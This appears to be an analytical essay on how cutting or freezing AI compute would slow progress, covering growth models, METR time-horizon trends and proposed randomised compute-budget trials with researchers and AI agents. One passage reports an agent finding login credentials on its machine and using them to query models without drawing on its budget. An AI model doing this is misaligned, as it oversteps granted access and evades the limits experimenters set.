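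Treating training as a flow matters more. If a forecaster divides the stock C by 10, the poorer company needs software ten times as good at every level of capability. With r at 2.5 and β at 1, it would be 25 times slower. If the stock stays the same and new training adds little to it, both companies need equally good software, and the poorer one would be 2.5 times slower. Treating training as a flow makes it 5 times slower.

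The formula describes the slowdown after the initial shock has passed. Suppose that at the moment of the cut, effective compute is growing 50× a year and software 10× a year, as in the earlier example, and that β is 1 and r is 2.5. Without any growing contribution from AI researchers, the equations give these times:

| Growth in effective compute from the starting point | Compute frozen | Compute cut tenfold, then frozen | Slowdown |
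|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 months | 18 months | 7.3 times |
| 10× | 1.0 years | 6.1 years | 5.8 times |
| 100× | 4.3 years | 22 years | 5.2 times |

The next model after a cut would therefore have a larger proportional delay than models several generations later, but a much shorter delay in years.

### Why the estimate is uncertain

Most of the uncertainty in the simulated slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. That rate matters because forecasters use it to infer β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If software improved quickly while research effort grew slowly, β can't be very large.

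N depends on how fast software improved. With a compute elasticity of 0.4, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI's chips and staff imply that research effort grew about 2.8× a year. If software improved 3× a year over the same period, β is about 0.94 and N is 4.9; if it improved 10× a year, β is about 0.45 and N is 3.8. Across Epoch AI's whole interval for software progress, from 2× to 50× a year, N falls from 5.7 to 3.3.

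The simulated median of 6 is higher than most of these values, at least partly because r grows during takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements, so once AI provides plenty of coders, experiments become the main constraint. With unlimited coding labour and the model's default settings, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would divide research effort by 10^0.65, or 4.5. With β at 1, N would be 6.7 instead of 5. The growth in r also fits the smaller slowdown from an earlier cut, when human researchers still do much of the work.

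The formula also assumes that the compute elasticity stays constant over a tenfold cut. In the model this is roughly true during takeoff, when experiments are already the bottleneck, but it may not be today. The six safety researchers' answers suggested that the elasticity rises as compute gets scarcer, which would make r larger.

A company might also divide its remaining compute differently. Suppose it used a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs before the cut and three tenths afterwards. With β at 1 and an elasticity of 0.4, its progress would slow by a factor of about 3 instead of 5. But in this model, a company with all its chips would speed up by the same factor if it made the same change, so the company with fewer chips would still be 5 times slower than a rival that had also rebalanced. The calculation may mean that labs spend too little on final training runs, but I am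 more inclined to doubt the elasticity, since labs presumably have reasons for spending so much on experiments.

### Freezing compute instead of cutting it

In the LessWrong comparison, the company that avoids the cut still has its compute frozen, so the estimate of 5 or 6 leaves out the effect of the compute growth that both companies lose. One of the AI Futures Model's developers simulated that loss separately, using Kokotajlo's parameter values and stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of either 2027 or 2029.

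| Compute growth stops | AI automates coding | From automated coding to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Freezing compute in 2027 makes the wait for automated coding about 4 times longer, while freezing it in 2029 extends the wait from 1.2 years to 2.2 years.

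The date of the freeze matters so much because a freeze removes only later growth. The developer estimates that experiment compute is now growing about 3× a year, slowing to 2× by 2030. At those rates, a company whose compute was frozen in 2027 would miss 8× to 27× growth by 2030. If the freeze came in 2029, the company would miss only 2× to 4× growth before the date when it would otherwise have automated coding.

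A simplified calculation gives roughly the same fourfold slowdown for 2027. Growth in experiment compute raises research effort by about 30–55% a year, and growth in human staff raises it by 10–20%, so compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in effort. If compute stops growing, software progress gradually slows to 30% of the pace it would otherwise have had, averaging about 50% over the first 12 years. Software provides roughly half of AI progress, and growth in training compute provides the other half. With software progress halved and training compute no longer growing, AI progresses at about a quarter of its original speed.

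This calculation leaves out automation, which could raise or lower the result. AI coders would replace some of the lost growth in effort, but in the model unlimited coding labour can raise effort at most 15-fold. The developer thinks the omitted effects roughly cancel out.

A tenfold cut followed by a freeze would delay AI by much more than either would alone. If freezing compute in 2027 means automating coding takes twelve years instead of three, and a tenfold cut makes progress another 5 times slower, coding would not be automated until the late 2080s. That date isn't reliable, because the two simulations used different settings and nobody can forecast AI research that far ahead. But a slowdown factor of 5 can't be applied directly to a forecast that assumes compute keeps growing.

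The delay also shrinks as the cut gets closer to the milestone. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis had used a similar method to model military strikes that destroy 90% of the leading lab's compute and damage the chip supply chain. The estimated delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years, but only six months if the strikes came shortly before the system would have finished training.

### Slower growth and longer tasks

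Whitfill and colleagues studied a milder case, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They assume that an AI agent's time horizon depends on effective compute. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, the horizon grows at γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software.

In their version of the research equation, experiment compute is the only input. Once progress has settled down, software grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If labs also keep the same balance between training and experiments, both grow at the rate of R&D compute as a whole, and

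growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, plots of time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should be straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after correcting for how far each model's training was from the best balance of model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

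This supports the model only weakly. There were just two families, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The lines also flattened slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven, because each further step then needed more compute.

Their forecast that one-month tasks at 50% reliability will be delayed from 2029 to 2033 uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Both financing and construction times make slower compute growth plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to raise spending tenfold at a time and check the results, rather than raise it a thousandfold at once.

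The formula works less well for a freeze in compute growth. It implies that time horizons stop growing when compute does, but in the underlying equation, software keeps improving at a declining pace. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this gradual adjustment because it is short when compute grows quickly. With λ at 1 and compute growing 3.5× a year, half the adjustment takes about seven months. At 1.5× a year it takes about 20 months, and if compute stops growing, software never settles into a new steady rate.

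The same equations suggest that a single tenfold cut would slow progress much less if compute then resumed its old growth rate. Progress would eventually return to its old pace, delayed by the time compute takes to grow tenfold, which is 1.8 years at 3.5× a year. The LessWrong slowdown is far larger because compute in that simulation never recovers.

### Is experiment compute the only input?

Progress depends more on compute in a model that leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues therefore added human staff to their model in an appendix, using Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI and staff growth of 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

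The appendix appears to give labour a weight of 0.67, although in Ho and Whitfill's work that was compute's share. If this is a mistake, it makes little difference, because with compute growing 3.5× a year, the reduction is about 42% with one weighting and 47% with the other. Staff have a small effect in both cases because their number grows much more slowly than compute.

AI systems that do research could change this, since their number and quality can grow much faster than those of human staff. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to see whether Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster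 compute growth was not the cause, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

If that is right, a model with experiment compute as its only research input omits something that now matters a great deal. But the evidence is hard to check. The public report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful because Anthropic removed it, and METR warned that its measure might exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and that the trend is otherwise unchanged.

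Compute would still matter even if AI agents contributed a lot to research, because the agents need chips too. The LessWrong analysis includes the loss of agents after a compute cut, but Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't represent it separately.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

METR's own time-horizon trend is a more direct test of whether progress is proportional to compute growth. METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January and found that the doubling time depended heavily on the starting date.

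| Models released | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Since 2024, horizons have grown about 2.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale as over the whole period. If progress were proportional to compute growth, a lab whose compute had been growing 3.5× a year would have needed growth of about 16× a year to produce this speedup. OpenAI's whole fleet of chips grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its R&D compute grew more slowly.

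In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, faster software progress can account for the difference, but it would have to be very fast. Whitfill and colleagues estimated software progress at 3.5× a year, with an interval from about 1.9× to 37×. If training compute grew 5× a year and γ stayed at 0.45, the trend since 2023 would imply software progress of about 14× a year, and the trend since 2024 would imply more than 100×. It seems more likely that γ changed, or that the short trend overstates the acceleration.

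*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, concludes that AI progress may depend less on compute than researchers had thought. Labs had improved their models quickly by scaling up reinforcement learning, without increasing total compute any faster than before. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than under the old seven-month trend, which is roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate.

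The essay still predicts that the faster growth will end. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of training compute, so labs could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Kokotajlo gives the same explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and expects growth to return towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute. In that case, proportionality could describe long periods reasonably well even though it failed for two years. A forecaster would still have to allow for the chance that researchers find another such method after compute growth slows.

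The choice of tasks could also explain part of the acceleration. METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of the set's 31 longest tasks. Some commenters on the essay noticed that horizons at 80% reliability seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after a burst of fast growth. But the Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up by about the same amount in early 2024, according to the essay.

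*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons were much less certain. The reanalysis could not rule out one important bias. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, which could affect the doubling time.

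Later models are harder still to place on the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and forecasts of month-long tasks go far beyond that limit. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark also overstates progress on real work. He cites OpenAI data showing that the length of internal research tasks AI completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If real research tasks have not followed the faster trend, proportionality may have failed since 2024 mainly on tasks that a computer can mark.

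## Randomising compute budgets

Growth models need a compute elasticity, which forecasters have had to estimate from polls, interviews and shares of spending. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring it with a randomised trial that would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare how much software innovation each researcher achieves. Without randomisation, the comparison would be misleading because labs tend to give chips to the people and projects they consider most promising.

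Ho and Whitfill also want scaling experiments to test how well methods that succeed in small training runs perform in large ones. If most methods work at both scales, researchers with few chips can find good ones in small runs, and compute is less of a bottleneck.

They don't expect experiments to settle the matter. Forecasters might still put the results into a flawed model, and frontier-scale checks are expensive. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges for prices and chip use, a run as large as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would cost about $170 million. Checking one method from each of 100 researchers at that scale would cost about $17 billion, so a realistic trial has to stop at a much smaller scale. Whitfill and Wu announced in 2025 that they planned randomised trials of their own.

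### A trial with human researchers

Suppose 120 experienced researchers each work alone for three months. All start from the same recipe for training a small language model and try to reduce the compute it needs. A lottery gives half of them 20 H100s each and the other half 2 each. They learn their budgets before they start so they can plan for them.

The organisers then train each researcher's best method with 10^22 FLOP and calculate its compute-equivalent gain over the original recipe. A researcher with 2 H100s could not have run this test, since three months on those chips provides only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger scale matters because a method's gain can depend on the compute used, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* showed. If the organisers also measure each gain at 10^20 FLOP, they get one of Ho and Whitfill's scaling experiments at little extra cost. *AI4AI-Bench*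 (2026) already scores AI agents similarly. Its agents have four hours on one chip and can check a proxy measure as often as they like, but they never see the data behind the final score.

The organisers could get a slowdown factor by collecting weekly submissions and recording how long each group took to reach the same gain, for example 1.3×. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar comparison to measure how well AI models choose and interpret experiments. If a human expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

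To prevent new spillovers, participants could not talk to one another or read papers published after the first day. The trial would then measure how less compute affects a researcher's own work. In the illustrative spillover model, an industry-wide cut reduces research effort by the same factor. Both groups would still have all the knowledge that existed on the first day, which is realistic for a future cut but not for an industry that had always had few chips.

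### How many researchers it would take

Researchers differ greatly in how fast they make progress. Suppose the logarithm of their speed follows a bell curve, and someone one standard deviation above the median makes progress three times as fast as the median researcher. That spread is a guess, meant to cover luck and measurement error as well as skill.

Half the time, two researchers with equal budgets would then differ in speed by a factor of more than 2.9. That is larger than the 2.5-fold slowdown Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a tenfold cut in compute. If they are right, a researcher with 2 chips would still be faster than one with 20 in about 28% of random pairs. If the budgets differed only twofold, the researcher with fewer chips would be faster 43% of the time at the same elasticity.

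For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

researchers, where s is the standard deviation of log speed and d is the logarithm of the slowdown factor. The table gives n for three assumptions about how much faster than the median someone one standard deviation above it works.

| Difference to detect | 2 times faster | 3 times faster | 5 times faster |
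|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut | 9 | 23 | 49 |
| 1.7-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut | 27 | 68 | 145 |
| 1.3-fold slowdown from halving compute | 99 | 247 | 529 |
| 4.4-fold slowdown rather than 2.5-fold | 24 | 60 | 128 |

Under the middle assumption, 46 researchers would be enough to show that a tenfold cut does some harm, which hardly anyone doubts. Distinguishing the poll-based slowdown of 2.5 from the interview-based slowdown of 4.4 would take 120, and a trial that only halved budgets would need almost 500. These numbers are somewhat too low, because some researchers would find no improvement and others might quit when they were assigned the small budget.

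Each person could instead work twice, once with each budget, in random order and on different tasks. If lasting differences in skill account for half the variation, the halving trial would need about 125 people instead of almost 500. But people who started with the larger budget would carry what they had learned into their second stint, which would make the smaller budget look less harmful.

The trial with 120 people would cost about $18 million, including the final tests, at the prices Jaffe and Sherburn used ($119 an hour for researchers and $2.50 an hour for an H100). OpenAI spent more than 250 times as much on R&D compute in 2024. Recruiting enough people would probably be harder than funding the trial. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts. All of them had the same budget of 40 GPU-hours, so the results can't be used to estimate a compute elasticity for humans.

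Even 20 H100s are few by frontier standards. NormalCorp, the imaginary future lab in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment, has 2,500 per researcher. Giving half the participants that many and the other half a tenth as many would cost about $900 million for the chips alone. The cheaper trial would measure the elasticity for individuals working alone on small models over three months. A whole lab might respond differently because it can move chips between projects.

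Cunningham and colleagues describe a more informative version, in which labs give teams random amounts of both labour and experiment compute. This would show how well researchers can substitute for compute. In the CES formula with a compute weight of 0.5, doubling the staff of a team that has lost 90% of its compute raises its research effort by 73% if σ is 2, but by only 5% if σ is 0.5. The lab would have to stop its teams from sharing results for months, which few companies would accept. Cunningham and colleagues consider such trials ideal but expensive, and suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute.

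### AI agents as subjects

An experimenter can run the same AI model many times, which removes the differences in skill that make human trials so large. Agents also cost less than people. In *TasteVal*, the best model cost $282 per run, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. At those prices, a trial with 247 runs in each group would cost about $140,000 with agents and $4.5 million with people. This cost advantage shrinks as compute budgets grow. The agents in *Athanor* (2026) used $10,800 of GPU time in a four-day research campaign, and running the agents made up only 9% of the total cost.

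Experimenters can also closely control an agent's budget and isolation. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), the agent works on a machine without a GPU and sends its training jobs to outside services. Those services check each request against the agent's remaining budget, so an experimenter can change the budget and leave everything else the same. The experimenter can also cut off internet access. Agents may still look for ways around the limits. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found login credentials on its machine and used them to query about 14 models without drawing on its budget. Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it.

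Running more copies of an agent does not provide more research problems to test it on. The best model in *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the human experts, but the 95% interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of that uncertainty came from having only eight tasks, on which results often differed by orders of magnitude. Testing the same agent on the same tasks at both budgets would remove some of this uncertainty. But compute may matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and finding out how common each kind is would require more tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each task.

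The experimenter must also decide whether the agent's own thinking counts as compute. In *TasteVal* it does not, and Opus 5.0 became more compute-efficient when it generated more text between experiments. An agent with fewer chips for experiments could therefore partly make up for the shortage by thinking longer. It could do this less after an industry-wide cut, because thinking needs chips too. A trial that limits only experiments measures the compute elasticity, while one that also limits thinking is closer to a cut in all R&D compute.

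### What agents have done with more compute

Several studies from 2026 compare agents that used different amounts of compute, and more compute usually helped little. In *RSIGym*, agents improve a language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the code that lets it use tools. Meng and colleagues doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000 in four cases. The score rose in three, but two of the gains were only 7 extra successes in 300 attempts and 5 in 267. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent almost twice as much and had 16 fewer successes in 267 attempts. Each case had only one run at each budget, so chance could explain most of these changes.

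*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved OpenAI's Codex agent from an older A6000 chip to eight H100s. The average score of its research papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that poor experiment design limits the agent more than compute does. However, the scores came from an automated reviewer, and the study also found that such reviewers overrate agents' papers compared with human reviewers. Their scores may also fail to rise when extra compute improves the research.

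*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring training efficiency. Its agents edited a script that trains a small language model, and each training job lasted either five or ten minutes. In 50 rounds with five-minute jobs, agents that worked in parallel found seven improvements, while a team that discussed each change first found three. But the study was about how to organise agents, and it scored each method in runs of the same length as the agents' own tests, so changing the compute also changed what counted as a good method. Scoring every method at a single scale that the agents had not used in their tests would avoid this problem.

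*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to agents' scores:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here N is the number of subagents, t is the running time, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula could help a lab decide how to use a fixed number of GPU-hours. But it assumes diminishing returns, so a good fit is weak evidence for them. Extra subagents add labour as well as compute, so the formula does not give a compute elasticity.

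In other studies, the agents decided how much compute to use. *ResearchGym* (2026) found a weak positive relationship between resources and results, with little improvement after about nine hours. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents could each use up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The number of hours used correlated at −0.21 with people's ratings of the models and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to two that other agents had trained with about 1,000. Weaker agents may need more attempts, so these correlations do not show how the same agent would perform with less compute.

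Taken at face value, the results suggest an elasticity near zero, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold cut. Meng and colleagues raised the budget instead of lowering it, and none of their agents used up even the smaller one. Agents also waste much of their compute. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models used only 52% of their GPU time for work that the answer required. Such an agent could lose almost half its compute without doing worse if it cut only the waste. A better trial would lower budgets until agents ran out, and repeat each run many times.

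The elasticity may also change as models improve. In *TasteVal*, 21% of GPT-5's runs beat their previous best result in the last 10 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. A smaller budget may therefore do more harm to the results of a more skilled agent.

Agents differ from human researchers in ways that affect how they would handle a compute shortage. Jaffe and Sherburn observed that the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also grouped several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea partway through, so it might save less compute than a person would. The agents in *Athanor* spent 87% of their working time waiting for jobs to finish. If labour and compute are complements,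 a cut in compute would hurt such fast workers more than human staff.

### What agents already know

Isolating an agent doesn't remove what it learned in training, including from papers by labs with enormous compute budgets. An agent with one chip can therefore recall a result instead of discovering it. This is also a spillover, and it makes compute look less important than it would be for new discoveries. Human researchers bring old knowledge too, but probably no person has read as much of the literature.

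The problem is worst on well-known tasks. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents try to reproduce past records from the NanoGPT speedrun, some with hints about the solution. The records are public, so newer models may have seen the answers. Taking away an agent's search tools does not solve this. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks, had no access to papers in the first phase but could still use whatever it remembered.

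Asking agents to beat the current record instead would make memory less useful, but the remaining gains are tiny. People and AI systems had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds before the system in *Aster* (2026) reduced it to 95.2 seconds, a 1.6% improvement. Even a tenfold difference in budget might therefore not produce a measurable difference in results.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks with no solutions online and kept them secret. Even on these tasks, agents mostly combined known methods. An AI model classified 540 of the agents' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no invented components in any of them. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so small tasks with a single chip may not require any. If frontier progress depends on inventions that take many experiments to find, these tasks leave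 out the research for which compute matters most.

An experimenter could also train a model only on text from before 2017 and see how much compute it needs to discover something like the Transformer. This would better resemble research in an industry with fewer chips, because the model could not have already read about the Transformer. But it would have far less text to learn from, especially about machine learning, and would probably be a poor researcher at any compute budget.

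### An agreed slowdown

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026, sought an agreed slowdown across the AI industry. If every leading lab took part, none could borrow ideas from a rival that hadn't slowed down, as labs could during the separate pauses of 2026. Researchers could also study the effect on whole labs at full scale. But there would be no comparison group, so they could only compare progress before and after the slowdown began.

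Such an estimate depends on how fast AI would have progressed without the agreement. Suppose METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days after a slowdown began. Progress would then be 2.2 times slower than the trend since 2024, when the doubling time was 89 days, but no slower than the trend since 2019.

Other changes would make the comparison even harder. Labs might rush to finish training runs before the start date, and the first models released afterwards would come mostly from earlier work. AI agents might also get better at research during the slowdown, making its effect look smaller. And if the agreement limited only large training runs and left labs all their chips, we would learn little from it about the effect of a compute cut.

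Some of these problems could be partly fixed. Forecasters could publish their predictions in advance, and the labs could draw the start date by lottery so that it did not follow a sudden jump in capabilities. There would still be only one slowdown to study. Labs could learn more by randomising budgets among their own teams at the same time, while letting the teams share ideas as usual. If a tenfold cut slowed those teams 1.6-fold and an equal cut across the industry slowed research 2.5-fold, the weight of shared research in the illustrative spillover model would be 0.5. That figure would be informative only if the before-and-after estimate were much more accurate than now seems likely.
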